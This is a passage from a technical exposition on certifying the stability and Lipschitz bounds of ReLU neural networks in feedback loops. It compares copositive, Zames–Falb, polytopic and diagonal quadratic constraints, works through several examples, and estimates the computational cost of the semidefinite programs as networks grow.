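The number a changes the weight from unit 3 to unit 1, and b is the weight from unit 2 to unit 3. At a = b = 0 the gain is 0.9605, so the small-gain condition already proves stability. The 2020 paper used the same network with both numbers between −8 and 8. The new comparison varied a from −2 to 2 and b from −10 to 10, and applied four tests across that rectangle.

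| Test | Terms the solver may use | Points (a, b) certified |
|---|---|---|
| I | Θ only | The region around (0, 0) |
| II | Θ and the products wᵢwⱼ | All of I and more, including (1.0, 1.4) |
| III | Θ, Zames–Falb and polytopic | All of I; a much larger region than II, but without (1.0, 1.4) |
| IV | Everything in III, and copositive multipliers | All of II and III, and further points |

Test IV used the usual substitute for copositivity, Q = S + N. The paper treats the combination in Test III as the strongest computable choice among existing multipliers for a single time step, so the additional points in Test IV are the main evidence for the new family.

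Test III fails at (1.0, 1.4) because W has a pair of complex eigenvalues of modulus about 1.04 there. Every constraint in Test III also holds for w = v, the function with slope one everywhere, so a successful test would also prove that the linear recursion x(k+1) = Wx(k) converges. With these eigenvalues the recursion diverges, so no choice of Zames–Falb and polytopic multipliers can succeed. Test II does not have this limitation because its constraint wᵀQ̂w ≥ 0 relies on w being nonnegative, which is false for w = v whenever v has a negative entry.

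Test II has limits of its own. For this network it amounts to finding positive weights θᵢ such that the weighted sum of squares Σθᵢwᵢ² shrinks when W is applied to any nonzero nonnegative w. Take w with a single nonzero entry, first in position 1 and then in position 3. Keeping only the terms with θ₁ and θ₃ gives

0.25 θ₃ < 0.916 θ₁ and (0.02 + a)² θ₁ < 0.947 θ₃,

which together force |0.02 + a| < 1.87. Test II therefore certifies nothing near the edges a = ±2. Adding unit 2 to the argument gives a second limit, |b(0.02 + a)| < 3.12. Only squares of weights appear in these bounds, so they treat a negative weight, which tends to switch the next unit off, like a positive one.

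Test II can also fail on a single-unit network where Test III succeeds. The first section's loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 1.2 ReLU(x(k)) can be proved stable using the constraint w(v − w) ≥ 0, the one-unit case of Zames–Falb. The small-gain condition fails because the linear part has gain 2.4, and Q̂ cannot make it hold with only one unit.

### The true stability region and the cost

The plots show where each test succeeds. They do not show which of the remaining points are unstable, so they cannot tell how much of the true stability region Test IV misses. It may be a good deal. Consider units 1 and 3 on their own, leaving out the weights from each unit to itself:

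x₁(k+1) = c w₃(k), x₃(k+1) = −0.5 w₁(k), with c = 0.02 + a.

After one step x₃ is never positive, so unit 3 stays off and the state reaches zero within three steps for any value of c. But a quadratic V = xᵀPx must decrease when the state moves from (1, 0) to (0, −0.5) and from (0, 1) to (c, 0). With p₁ and p₃ the diagonal entries of P, this requires p₃/4 < p₁ and c²p₁ < p₃, hence |c| < 2. No multiplier can remove this limit, because both steps occur in the system. In the full network the other weights also matter, and determining whether the uncertified points are stable would take other evidence, such as a diverging trajectory or the later tests based on the dual program.

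The paper reports no run times either. Test III has 64 matrix conditions of size six, while the copositive term adds one 12 × 12 semidefinite matrix and one nonnegative matrix. Each further unit doubles the number of polytopic conditions but adds only two rows to Q. Judging by size alone, the polytopic multipliers, which were already standard, require the most computation in Test IV as networks grow.

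### Setting the semidefinite part to zero

As the first section noted, a positive semidefinite Q never helps a certificate. The same reasoning applies to the semidefinite part S of Q = S + N, because Q enters the matrix L through

RᵀEᵀQER = RᵀEᵀSER + RᵀEᵀNER.

The first term on the right is positive semidefinite, so removing it leaves L negative definite with the same P and N. N alone can therefore certify everything that S + N can.

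The diagonal entries of N are also unnecessary, since they only add terms in rᵢ². For six units, S and N have 78 free entries each. Dropping S and the diagonal of N leaves 66 entries and removes the 12 × 12 semidefinite condition. Test IV would have certified the same points with these 66 entries alone.

For this family, the relaxation to S + N therefore reduces to requiring nonnegative entries. Nishinaka and colleagues later used a purely nonnegative Q on the grounds that copositivity is intractable. By the argument above, their choice is no more conservative than S + N.

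Any loss comes from leaving out copositive matrices that are not sums of this kind, which exist only when the network has three or more units. The six-unit network is large enough for them, but the experiment's plots do not show whether such a Q would have certified more points.

The argument also requires Q to appear in a single term that the solver can reduce freely. If one multiplier had to satisfy several copositivity conditions, each condition could have its own semidefinite part, leaving no common S to subtract.

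### A free diagonal in place of the older families

Without S, the copositive family alone cannot certify the simple one-unit loop above. The loop needs the term 2q w(v − w) with q > 0, but a nonnegative N provides 2N₁₂ (w − v)w, which has the opposite sign. Both terms are zero on the graph of the ReLU, but only the first helps off the graph. In Tests III and IV, the Zames–Falb multipliers supplied a term with the required sign.

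*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) closed the gap by adding the term 2(w − v)ᵀJw, where J is a diagonal matrix whose entries may have either sign. This term uses the first section's equation wᵢ(wᵢ − vᵢ) = 0 for each unit, weighted by that unit's entry in J. The reduced set of multipliers consists of a copositive Q of size 2n and the free diagonal J.

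They also proved that J and a nonnegative Q together contain every Zames–Falb multiplier for a single time step. To see this, write

2wᵀK(v − w) = Σᵢⱼ (−2Kᵢⱼ) wᵢ(wⱼ − vⱼ).

The off-diagonal entries of K are at most zero, so their terms have nonnegative coefficients and fit into Q. The diagonal entries go into J. This construction does not use the Zames–Falb conditions on row and column sums, so those conditions are unnecessary for ReLU networks.

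The weights Θ become redundant too. Each small-gain term equals

θᵢ(vᵢ² − wᵢ²) = θᵢ(wᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2θᵢwᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ).

The square only makes negative definiteness harder, and J already covers the rest. The remaining ingredients of Test IV are the nonnegative entries, J and the polytopic multipliers. The theorem does not cover the polytopic multipliers, and Test IV always included them, so the experiment does not show whether their 64 conditions still contributed anything.

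The 2023 paper does report computing times for the smaller combination of J and nonnegative entries, but for a different problem, bounding how far the output of a feedforward network can move when its input stays within a given distance of a chosen point. With six units and three inputs, the solver took 0.053 seconds. The second example was a classifier of handwritten digits with 500 units, too many to treat directly. For inputs within 0.1 of one image, all but 26 units were certain to stay on or stay off, and replacing those with linear terms or zero left the output unchanged for these inputs. The reduced problem still took 2,289 seconds. Its matrix inequality has 811 rows, of which 784 belong to the pixels of the image and 26 to the ReLU units, so most of that time is probably due to the size of the input.

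## A four-unit loop tested with every valid quadratic constraint

On the six-unit network, the test certified more points with each family of multipliers added, but the experiment did not show whether another family would certify still more. Vahedi Noori and colleagues removed that uncertainty by describing every multiplier M that is valid for n ReLU units. If a test with this complete set fails, adding another quadratic constraint on the same units cannot make it succeed.

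### The 2ⁿ copositivity conditions

Let D be a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are all 1 or −1. There are 2ⁿ such sign matrices. The theorem states that the constraint

[v; w]ᵀ M [v; w] ≥ 0 for every v, with w = ReLU(v),

holds exactly when the n × n matrix

C_D = [D; (I+D)/2]ᵀ M [D; (I+D)/2]

is copositive for every D.

Suppose first that every C_D is copositive. For any v, let r be the vector of its entries' absolute values, and let D be the diagonal matrix with 1 where vᵢ ≥ 0 and −1 elsewhere, so that v = Dr. The diagonal of (I+D)/2 is 1 for units that are on and 0 for units that are off, so w = (I+D)/2 · r. The quadratic form therefore equals rᵀC_D r, which is nonnegative because C_D is copositive and r is nonnegative.

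For the other direction, suppose M is valid, and take any D and any r with nonnegative entries. When the input to the units is v = Dr, a unit with Dᵢᵢ = 1 receives rᵢ ≥ 0 and outputs rᵢ, while a unit with Dᵢᵢ = −1 receives −rᵢ ≤ 0 and outputs zero. The output is again (I+D)/2 · r, so rᵀC_D r is the value of a valid constraint and cannot be negative.

For one unit and M = [a, b; b, c], the two conditions are

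a + 2b + c ≥ 0 (unit on) and a ≥ 0 (unit off).

The first section's multiplier [0, q; q, −2q] gives zero in both, which is why q could have either sign.

The polytopic multipliers also involved one matrix per activation pattern. Requiring C_D to be positive definite instead of copositive gives exactly the polytopic conditions, so the difference is that the polytopic conditions ignore the signs of v.

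For some loops, the complete set of valid quadratic constraints adds no conservatism. One example is the recurrent network x(k+1) = W ReLU(x(k)), where v = x. If some quadratic V decreases on every step from a nonzero state, the change in V is a quadratic form in (v, w) that is negative on the graph of the ReLU. Reversing its sign and subtracting a small multiple of |v|² + |w|² gives a valid multiplier M, which makes L a negative multiple of the identity. The test therefore succeeds whenever such a V exists, provided the copositivity conditions are enforced exactly. The same argument works whenever D₁₁ is zero and C₁ is square and invertible. It fails when there are more units than states. In the first section's two-unit plant, v = (x, −x) always lies on a line, but M must be valid for every v in the plane.

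### Which functions satisfy every constraint

A quadratic form has the same value at (v, w) and (−v, −w). Every quadratic constraint that holds for the ReLU therefore also holds for min(v, 0), whose graph is the ReLU's graph rotated 180 degrees about the origin. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that no other function satisfies all the valid constraints, assuming there are at least two units and each unit's output depends only on its own input.

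The argument uses only a few of the constraints. The complete set contains both wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0 and its negative, so each unit's output is either 0 or its input. It also requires the product of any two entries of r = [w − v; w] from different units to be nonnegative, so these entries cannot have opposite signs. We now give unit 1 an input of 1.

If unit 1 outputs 1 when its input is 1, no entry of unit 2 can be negative. Then w₂ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ v₂ for every input v₂, so unit 2 is a ReLU. Unit 2 also outputs 1 when its input is 1, so the same reasoning with the units exchanged shows that unit 1 is a ReLU at all inputs. If unit 1 outputs 0 when its input is 1, then w₁ − v₁ = −1, every entry of unit 2 must be at most zero, and both units are min(v, 0). The same argument applies to any further unit.

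The proof relies on products between units, so it does not apply to a single unit. The functions w = v and w = 0 satisfy all one-unit constraints, as does any function that jumps between them. A certificate for the first section's loop x(k+1) = ax(k) + b ReLU(x(k)) therefore also covers a loop that multiplies the state by a or a + b at each step, in any order. This also shows why that test needs both |a| < 1 and |a + b| < 1.

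When V is quadratic, having to cover the ReLU's mirror image as well adds no conservatism. Replacing the ReLU by its mirror image reflects every trajectory through the origin, which leaves the values of V unchanged because V(x) = V(−x).

### One condition of size 2n instead of 2ⁿ of size n

The reduced set looks like a much smaller family. It combines the previous section's copositive Q of size 2n with the free diagonal J:

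M = Eᵀ(Q + [0, J; J, 0])E.

To compare it with the complete set, we can write any M as EᵀZE because E is invertible. The constraint then becomes rᵀZr ≥ 0, where r has two entries for each unit, wᵢ − vᵢ and wᵢ, at most one of which is nonzero. C_D is therefore the submatrix of Z that keeps, for each unit, the row and column for wᵢ if the unit is on, or for wᵢ − vᵢ if it is off. The n entries of Z that link the two rows of the same unit appear in none of the 2ⁿ conditions, so they can take any value, and J represents this freedom.

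It follows that M belongs to the reduced set if one can fill in these n entries so that the whole of Z becomes copositive. This always works. Let a and b be the two diagonal entries of Z for one unit, and put √(ab) in the open position between them. Take any nonnegative r, and let s and t be its two entries for that unit. With the other entries of r held fixed, the form is

(√a s + √b t)² + terms linear in s and t + a constant.

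Slide s and t along the segment on which √a s + √b t does not change. The square stays the same and the rest is linear, so the form is smallest at one end of the segment, where s or t is zero. Doing this for one unit after another leads to a vector with at most one nonzero entry per unit, without ever raising the value of the form. At that vector the form is nonnegative by the 2ⁿ conditions, so it was nonnegative at the original r too. (If a or b is zero, add a small positive number to the diagonal of Z first and let it shrink to zero.)

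Both descriptions therefore give the same multipliers, so the reduced set is not smaller. One uses 2ⁿ copositive matrices of size n, and the other uses a single copositive matrix of size 2n.

They come apart once a solver replaces "copositive" by the sum S + N. For one or two units, Q has at most four rows, the replacement is exact in both descriptions, and the two tests certify the same loops. With three units the Horn matrix H already separates them. Let

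q = (w₁ − v₁, w₂ − v₂, w₁, w₂, w₃).

All entries of q are nonnegative, so qᵀHq ≥ 0 is a valid constraint. The relaxed complete set contains this constraint because each of the set's conditions concerns a 3 × 3 matrix. The relaxed reduced set does not contain it. J can change only the entries that link w₁ − v₁ with w₁ and w₂ − v₂ with w₂, and their positions, (1, 3) and (2, 4), are not neighbours on the Horn circle. The proof in the second section that H is not a sum S + N used only the diagonal and the neighbouring entries, so it still applies for every choice of J.

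### Zames–Falb multipliers and scaling

Every Zames–Falb constraint holds for the ReLU, so it lies in the complete set and hence in the reduced set. By the previous section's proof, it also lies in the relaxed reduced set. In their paper on recurrent networks, Vahedi Noori and colleagues combine all terms that pair w with w − v into wᵀK̃(w − v), where K̃ is a Metzler matrix, meaning that its off-diagonal entries are nonnegative and its diagonal is arbitrary. For every doubly hyperdominant K, symmetric or not, −K is Metzler.

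The same paper also checks whether the ReLU's positive homogeneity, ReLU(βv) = β ReLU(v) for β ≥ 0, yields new constraints. This property allows each unit to be rescaled by its own nonnegative factor before a constraint is applied. Rescaling does enlarge the Zames–Falb family on its own. For example, scaling K = [1, −1; −1, 1] by the factors 1 and 2 gives [1, −2; −2, 4], which is outside the family because its first row sums to −1. Rescaling adds nothing to the larger family, because Metzler matrices stay Metzler and elementwise nonnegative matrices stay nonnegative.

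### The four-unit example

To bound the ℓ2 gain with the complete set, the solver minimises γ² over P, M and one matrix N_D for each sign matrix, subject to

P positive semidefinite, L negative definite, C_D − N_D positive semidefinite and N_D ≥ 0 entrywise, for all 2ⁿ matrices D.

With the reduced set, a single pair of conditions replaces the last two:

Q − N positive semidefinite and N ≥ 0 entrywise.

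For four units, the complete set consists of 16 conditions on 4 × 4 matrices, and the reduced set consists of one condition on an 8 × 8 matrix. The previous section showed that the semidefinite part and the diagonal of N are unnecessary when Q appears only once, which leaves the reduced set with 24 nonnegative numbers and the four free entries of J. The complete set cannot be simplified this way, because each C_D may need its own semidefinite part.

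Vahedi Noori and colleagues applied both programs to a loop with four ReLU units and increased a factor that scales the feedback.

| | Reduced set | Complete set |
|---|---|---|
| Copositivity conditions | 1 of size 8 | 16 of size 4 |
| Largest scaling certified stable | about 0.699 | about 1.1016 |
| Time for 20 gain bounds | 17.5 s | 22.1 s |

The complete set certifies a range 58 per cent longer and takes 26 per cent more time. The extra conditions add little computing time at this size, but their number doubles with each additional unit.

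By the filling-in argument above, the reduced set gives the same family of multipliers as the full set, so the entire gap between 0.699 and 1.1016 comes from the relaxation. S + N is exact for 4 × 4 matrices but not for 8 × 8 ones, and a solver that could impose true copositivity on the 8 × 8 matrix would also reach 1.1016. This loss is far larger than in the two-unit plant or in Kharitenko's second-order plant.

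It also means there are two ways to close the gap. One is to list the activation patterns, as the complete set does. The other is to keep the single matrix of size 2n and move up Parrilo's hierarchy. By the argument at the end of the second section, each scaling below 1.1016 has a finite level that suffices. For a fixed level, the number of equations grows polynomially with n. Level 1 for an 8 × 8 matrix is a small problem, with eight semidefinite matrices of size eight and 120 equations, but it is not clear in advance how much of the gap it would close.

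Above 1.1016, the loop may be unstable, or it may be stable without a quadratic V that this test can find. The multipliers can no longer explain why the test fails there, except that each must be valid for every v, including any v that the loop never produces.

Users with larger networks have so far chosen the reduced set. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, call the complete set "computationally prohibitive" across all hidden units. For a given set of inputs, they bound the outputs of the ACAS Xu networks, which have six hidden layers and are a standard benchmark from aircraft collision avoidance. They split the units into blocks of at most ten and apply the reduced set within each block, in addition to constraints on each unit separately. This narrowed the average interval for the first output from 182.2 to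 128.2 and raised the average solver time per bound from 8.3 to 239 seconds.

Part of that time was probably avoidable. Khalife and colleagues keep the semidefinite part of Q, which adds a semidefinite condition of size 20 for each block of ten units. Here too, Q appears only in a matrix that must be negative semidefinite, so dropping the semidefinite part would not have changed any of the bounds.

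### Constraints on differences

Stability compares a trajectory with the equilibrium. Other questions compare two arbitrary inputs, most often the question of how large a network's Lipschitz constant is. Let v and v̂ be two inputs to the units, with outputs w and ŵ, and write δv = v − v̂ and δw = w − ŵ. An incremental constraint requires

[δv; δw]ᵀ M [δv; δw] ≥ 0 for every pair v, v̂.

Biases cancel in the differences, so they cause no trouble here. For a network f(x) = W₁ ReLU(W₀x + b₀) + b₁ with one hidden layer, ℓ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant if

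|W₁δw|² − ℓ²|δx|² + [W₀δx; δw]ᵀ M [W₀δx; δw] ≤ 0 for all δx and δw.

The proof drops the term with M, as in the stability test.

The usual choice of M comes from LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues proposed in 2019. A ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so δwᵢ(δvᵢ − δwᵢ) ≥ 0 for each unit, and LipSDP takes a weighted sum of these inequalities with nonnegative weights. In the notation above, M = [0, T; T, −2T] with T diagonal. The original paper also included a more accurate version, in which T could contain terms λ(eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ that couple two units, much as Zames–Falb multipliers do.

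This version was wrong, as Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed. The coupling term amounts to the claim that

(δw₁ − δw₂)((δv₁ − δv₂) − (δw₁ − δw₂)) ≥ 0.

If v = (0, 1) and v̂ = (−1, 0), both inputs rise by 1 from v̂ to v. The first unit moves along the flat part of the ReLU and the second along the sloped part, so δw = (0, 1) and the left side is −1. The Zames–Falb inequality applies to two points on the same graph, but the increments of two units need not lie on a common graph.

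Pauli and colleagues also describe a network for which the coupled test gives a false result. It has one input, two tanh units that receive −x − 1 and −x + 1, and an output equal to the difference of the two units plus a constant. Its output is close to cos x between −π/2 and π/2, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. The inputs of the two units always differ by the same amount, so δv₁ = δv₂. With λ = 1, the coupling term contributes −2(δw₁ − δw₂)², which more than cancels the squared change in the output, (δw₁ − δw₂)². The condition then holds for every ℓ > 0, which wrongly implies that the network is constant.

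Later work mostly went back to diagonal T. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) cites the counterexamples as its reason. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also uses the diagonal version and points out that even this version scales badly to deep and wide networks.

Valid couplings between units do exist, and Vahedi Noori and colleagues describe all of them. The proof follows the one for the complete set, with a sign matrix for each of the two inputs. If v has signs D and v̂ has signs D̂, then

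[δv; δw] = [D, −D̂; (I+D)/2, −(I+D̂)/2] [|v|; |v̂|],

where |v| and |v̂| now stand for the vectors of absolute values. M is valid exactly when multiplying it by this matrix on the right and by the transpose on the left gives a copositive matrix of size 2n, for each of the 4ⁿ pairs (D, D̂).

They tested the result on a network with three ReLU units:

| | Diagonal T | Complete incremental set |
|---|---|---|
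| Lipschitz bound | 1.2528 | 1.1817 |
| Time | 0.3 s | 3.6 s |

Sampling pairs of inputs gave a lower bound of 1.1817, which matches the new upper bound to four decimals, so the diagonal bound was 6 per cent too high. The relaxation can be loose for matrices of size six, as used here, but it evidently was not in this case. Enumeration could also have found the value for such a small network, because three units have at most eight activation patterns and the Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among the linear maps for the patterns that occur. Incremental constraints are more useful inside larger semidefinite programs, where the network is only one component.

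Most of the 4ⁿ conditions are redundant. If a unit is on for both inputs, then δwᵢ = δvᵢ, and if it is off for both, δwᵢ = 0. If it is on for one and off for the other, δwᵢ can take any value from 0 to δvᵢ. This range includes the values from the other two cases, so only pairs with D̂ = −D are needed. Exchanging v and v̂ turns D into −D without changing the constraint, which halves the number again. This leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ conditions, or four instead of 64 for the three-unit network. Dropping the rest cannot loosen the bound, because the solver can then choose from more multipliers, all of them still valid.

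In each of these cases, δwᵢ = θᵢδvᵢ with θᵢ between 0 and 1, and the θᵢ of different units are independent. M is therefore valid exactly when [I; Δ]ᵀM[I; Δ] is positive semidefinite for every diagonal Δ with entries between 0 and 1. The older polytopic multipliers of the previous section use the same condition, except that they require definite matrices and add a requirement that reduces the condition to finitely many checks but excludes some valid M. Because the condition depends only on the slope bounds, every constraint in the incremental set also holds for tanh and any other function with slopes between 0 and 1, even if each unit uses a different one.

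### An activation that needs only two conditions

The number of copositivity conditions depends on the activation function. A leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope instead of zero for negative inputs, has 2ⁿ conditions like those of the ReLU, except that the negative of that slope replaces each zero on the diagonal of (I+D)/2. The Householder activation, by contrast, acts on a whole vector v. For a fixed unit vector u, it outputs v if uᵀv ≥ 0. Otherwise it outputs Hv, the reflection of v across the hyperplane through the origin orthogonal to u, where H = I − 2uuᵀ. For two inputs and u = (1, −1)/√2, this function sorts the two numbers. Designers of networks with small Lipschitz constants use it because it preserves the length of v.

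Its complete set consists of the matrices M for which

[I; I]ᵀ M [I; I] and [I; H]ᵀ M [I; H]

are both positive semidefinite, whatever the length of v. The reason is that each of the two linear pieces applies on a half-space. A quadratic form that is nonnegative on a half-space is nonnegative everywhere, since of v and −v at least one lies in the half-space and the form has the same value at both. The orthants on which a ReLU layer is linear are much smaller, and a form can be nonnegative on an orthant and negative elsewhere, which is exactly what makes a matrix copositive without being positive semidefinite.

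The two conditions need no relaxation, but the constraints they describe are also weaker. As with a single ReLU unit, these constraints hold for any function that equals either v or Hv at each point, so they don't capture which side of the hyperplane v lies on. Constraints for a layer with several Householder activations can capture some of this information, because the relative signs of the products uᵀv then matter. With k activations there are 2ᵏ sign combinations, and each condition applies to an intersection of k half-spaces. For k ≥ 2, positive semidefiniteness is again stricter than validity requires.

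## How the test grows from four units to a thousand

On the four-unit loop, the complete set took only slightly longer than the reduced set. The gap widens quickly as the number of units grows, because the complete set has 2ⁿ copositivity conditions and the reduced set always has one.

### Counting the unknowns

In the relaxed complete set, each sign matrix D has its own nonnegative matrix N_D. The diagonal of N_D is unnecessary because the semidefinite part can absorb it. That leaves n(n−1)/2 nonnegative unknowns per condition, or 2ⁿ·n(n−1)/2 in total, in addition to the n(2n+1) entries of M.

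The reduced set needs only the n(2n−1) off-diagonal entries of one symmetric matrix of size 2n, and n of these entries may have either sign because J contributes to them. Diagonal constraints use one number per unit.

| Units n | Complete set: semidefinite blocks of size n | Complete set: nonnegative unknowns | Reduced set: multiplier unknowns | Diagonal constraints: unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
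| 4 | 16 | 96 | 28 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 46,080 | 190 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 199,229,440 | 780 | 20 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 6 × 10³³ | 19,900 | 100 |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | about 5 × 10³⁰⁶ | 1,999,000 | 1,000 |

All three tests also include the unknowns in P, whose number depends on how many states the loop has. When the plant has few states and the network is large, these unknowns add little to the size of each test.

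Arceo and Lauber note in *Copositive Conditions for LMI-Based Controller and Observer Design* that interior-point methods solve linear matrix inequalities in polynomial time. But the time is polynomial in the size of the program, which grows exponentially with n when the complete set is used. Vahedi Noori and colleagues therefore recommend the complete set where computing resources allow and expect larger networks to need subsets of it.

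### One step of an interior-point method

Call the unknowns z₁, …, z_m, so that L = L₀ + z₁L₁ + … + z_mL_m with fixed matrices Lᵢ. An interior-point method replaces the constraints with penalties. In its simplest form, it minimises

τγ² − log det(−L) − Σ log zᵢ

for a fixed number τ > 0, where the sum covers the unknowns that must be nonnegative. (Every other semidefinite constraint, such as the one on P, adds its own log det term.) The penalties grow without bound as L approaches a singular matrix or some zᵢ approaches zero, so the search stays strictly inside the allowed set. The solver takes a Newton step, which means that it approximates the function by a quadratic at the current point and moves towards the minimum of that quadratic. It then raises τ, which gives γ² more weight against the penalties, and repeats. A few dozen steps are usually enough.

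Each Newton step requires the solution of m linear equations in m unknowns. The coefficients are the second derivatives of the function. Apart from the terms 1/zᵢ² on the diagonal, the penalty on L contributes

tr(Y Lᵢ Y Lⱼ), with Y = (−L)⁻¹,

to the entry in row i and column j.

In the reduced set, almost none of these entries is zero. Each unknown there is the weight of a product rᵢrⱼ, where r = [w − v; w]. Every rᵢ is a linear function aᵢᵀ[x; w] of the state and the unit outputs, so the matrix that belongs to the product is aᵢaⱼᵀ + aⱼaᵢᵀ. Writing gᵢⱼ = aᵢᵀYaⱼ, the entry that links the weight of rᵢrⱼ to the weight of rₖrₗ is

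2(gᵢₖgⱼₗ + gᵢₗgⱼₖ).

Y is the inverse of a matrix, and the inverse of a sparse matrix is generally full, so even a sparsely connected network gives a dense system of equations. The solver must store a matrix of about m² numbers and perform about m³/3 multiplications to factorise it. Commercial solvers use a more refined method that works on the program and its dual together, but the linear system is the same size.

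### Two limits

At eight bytes per number, the reduced set needs about 32n⁴ bytes for this matrix:

- 3 GB for 100 units
- 51 GB for 200 units
- 32 TB for 1,000 units

Doubling the number of units multiplies the memory by 16 and the factorisation time by 64. At 10¹¹ operations per second, a plausible rate for a desktop computer, one factorisation takes about half a minute for 100 units, half an hour for 200 and ten months for 1,000.

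Giving the solver one equation for each entry of L, instead of treating L as a function of the unknowns, reduces these figures. The linear system then has one row per equation, or about n²/2 rows instead of 2n². For a plant with four states, the matrix shrinks to 0.24 GB at 100 units and 2 TB at 1,000. Its size still grows as n⁴, and a computer with 16 GB runs out of memory at about 295 units instead of 150. Solvers that search only over low-rank matrices avoid the dense matrix.

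For the complete set, the dense matrix takes 17 GB at ten units. Much of it is zero because the unknowns in N_D appear only in the condition for D. A solver that exploits this can eliminate the conditions one at a time, but it still has to store the unknowns, which take 1.6 GB at 20 units, 80 GB at 25 and 3.7 TB at 30. Exponential growth therefore limits the complete set to somewhere between ten and thirty units, while polynomial growth limits the reduced set to a few hundred.

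These limits are calculated, and the published examples stay well below them. The complete set has been tried on four units. For the 26 units that remained in the digit classifier of Ebihara and colleagues, the reduced set has 1,326 unknowns and a matrix of only 14 MB. The long run time probably comes from the 811 rows of the matrix inequality. Computing the entries tr(YLᵢYLⱼ) from dense matrices of that size takes over a thousand times as much arithmetic as factorising the matrix they form. A solver could avoid most of this work by using the formula with gᵢⱼ, but general-purpose solvers may not detect the structure.

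Diagonal constraints can handle much larger networks. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) solved the full program for 60 layers of 50 units on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, but the solver ran out of memory at 80 layers. The matrix for 4,000 unknowns takes only 128 MB, so it cannot have caused the failure. A more likely cause is the single semidefinite block with more than 4,000 rows, together with its working copies and problem data. The calculated limits are therefore upper bounds, and a solver may fail well below them.

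### Which activation patterns can occur

The complete set has a condition for every activation pattern, but a given loop may never produce most of these patterns. Suppose that there is no disturbance and that v = Cx, with v not depending on w. Let d now be the number of state variables. Unit i switches on or off where row i of C times x is zero, which is a hyperplane through the origin. The n hyperplanes cut the state space into cones, and each cone has one activation pattern.

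Let R(n, d) be the number of cones when the hyperplanes are in general position, meaning that any d rows of C (or all of them, if there are fewer) are linearly independent. Adding the n-th hyperplane splits every cone that it passes through. The other n − 1 hyperplanes cut it into R(n−1, d−1) pieces, one for each cone that it splits, so

R(n, d) = R(n−1, d) + R(n−1, d−1).

Together with R(1, d) = R(n, 1) = 2, this gives

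R(n, d) = 2 Σ_{k<d} C(n−1, k),

where C(n−1, k) is the binomial coefficient. With two states, 20 units produce 40 patterns out of 1,048,576.

The other 1,048,536 conditions can be dropped because M still satisfies its inequality for every v that the loop can produce, which is all that the stability proof uses. This reduces the number of nonnegative unknowns from 199 million to 40 × 190 = 7,600. The test may also become less conservative, and cannot become more so, because fewer conditions leave more multipliers to choose from.

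One can go further and remove v, w and M from the test. On the cone with sign matrix D, the loop is linear:

x(k+1) = A_D x(k), with A_D = A + ½B₁(I + D)C.

If the cone has d edges, its points are x = Er, where the columns of E point along the edges and r has nonnegative entries. V = xᵀPx decreases on the cone exactly when

rᵀEᵀ(P − A_DᵀPA_D)Er > 0

for every nonzero nonnegative r. This is a strict copositivity condition of size d instead of n. A cone with more than d edges can be divided into cones with d edges first. Stability tests for piecewise-affine systems, whose dynamics are affine on each of finitely many regions, follow this pattern.

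Diananda's theorem, from the second section, shows that the semidefinite-plus-nonnegative relaxation is exact up to size four. For a plant with at most four states, the region-by-region test therefore finds a quadratic V whenever one exists, however many units the controller has. Two states and 1,000 units give 2,000 cones, each with one nonnegative unknown, and the dense matrix would take 32 MB. The reduced set would need terabytes for the same controller and could still miss a valid V.

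In the first section's two-unit plant, both units are off only at x = 0. The region-by-region test therefore leaves out this pattern, which made the diagonal constraints fail.

### Why the saving fades

The number of cones grows roughly like n^(d−1) when d is fixed and n is large:

| State variables d | 20 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 382 | 9,902 | 999,002 |
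| 4 | 2,320 | 323,600 | 332,336,000 |
| 6 | 33,328 | about 151 million | about 1.65 × 10¹³ |

With 20 units and ten states, exactly half of all patterns occur, and with 20 states all of them do. A recurrent network of the form x(k+1) = W ReLU(x(k)) has as many states as units, so counting only the patterns that occur gives no reduction. A disturbance that enters v adds its dimensions to those of the state.

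Biases and further layers change the count but not this picture. With biases, the hyperplanes no longer share a point, and the maximum number of regions rises to Σ_{k≤d} C(n, k), which is 211 for 20 units and a two-dimensional state. In a deeper network, the surface on which a later unit switches bends wherever an earlier unit switches. For two layers of ten units without biases and a two-dimensional state, the first layer makes 20 cones and the second can cut each into at most 11, giving at most 220 patterns.

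### Methods that enumerate the regions

The largest reported enumerations are of networks used as certificates rather than as controllers. The geometry is the same, since such a network is also a piecewise-affine function of the state. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) check barrier certificates in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*. A barrier certificate is a function h for which the set h ≥ 0 contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and no trajectory can leave that set.

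If h is a ReLU network, its gradient is constant on each of its linear regions. A boundary region is a full-dimensional linear region that contains a (d−1)-dimensional piece of the boundary h = 0. Ren and colleagues prove that trajectories stay in the set exactly when the gradient times the system's velocity is nonnegative at every boundary point in each boundary region. The algorithm takes one point where h is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it finds a boundary region. It then solves small linear programs to find which of that region's facets the boundary crosses, moves across them to the neighbouring regions, and repeats this until it finds no new regions. If the boundary is connected, this finds every boundary region.

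The table shows the largest one-layer network for each of the four test systems. The third column gives the maximum total number of regions, calculated with the formula that includes biases.

| State variables | Units | Maximum number of regions | Boundary regions found | Enumeration time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 8,257 | 188 | 205 s |
| 3 | 96 | 147,537 | 2,584 | 416 s |
| 4 | 48 | 213,053 | 8,762 | 9,913 s |
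| 6 | 20 | 60,460 | 7,087 | 18,602 s |

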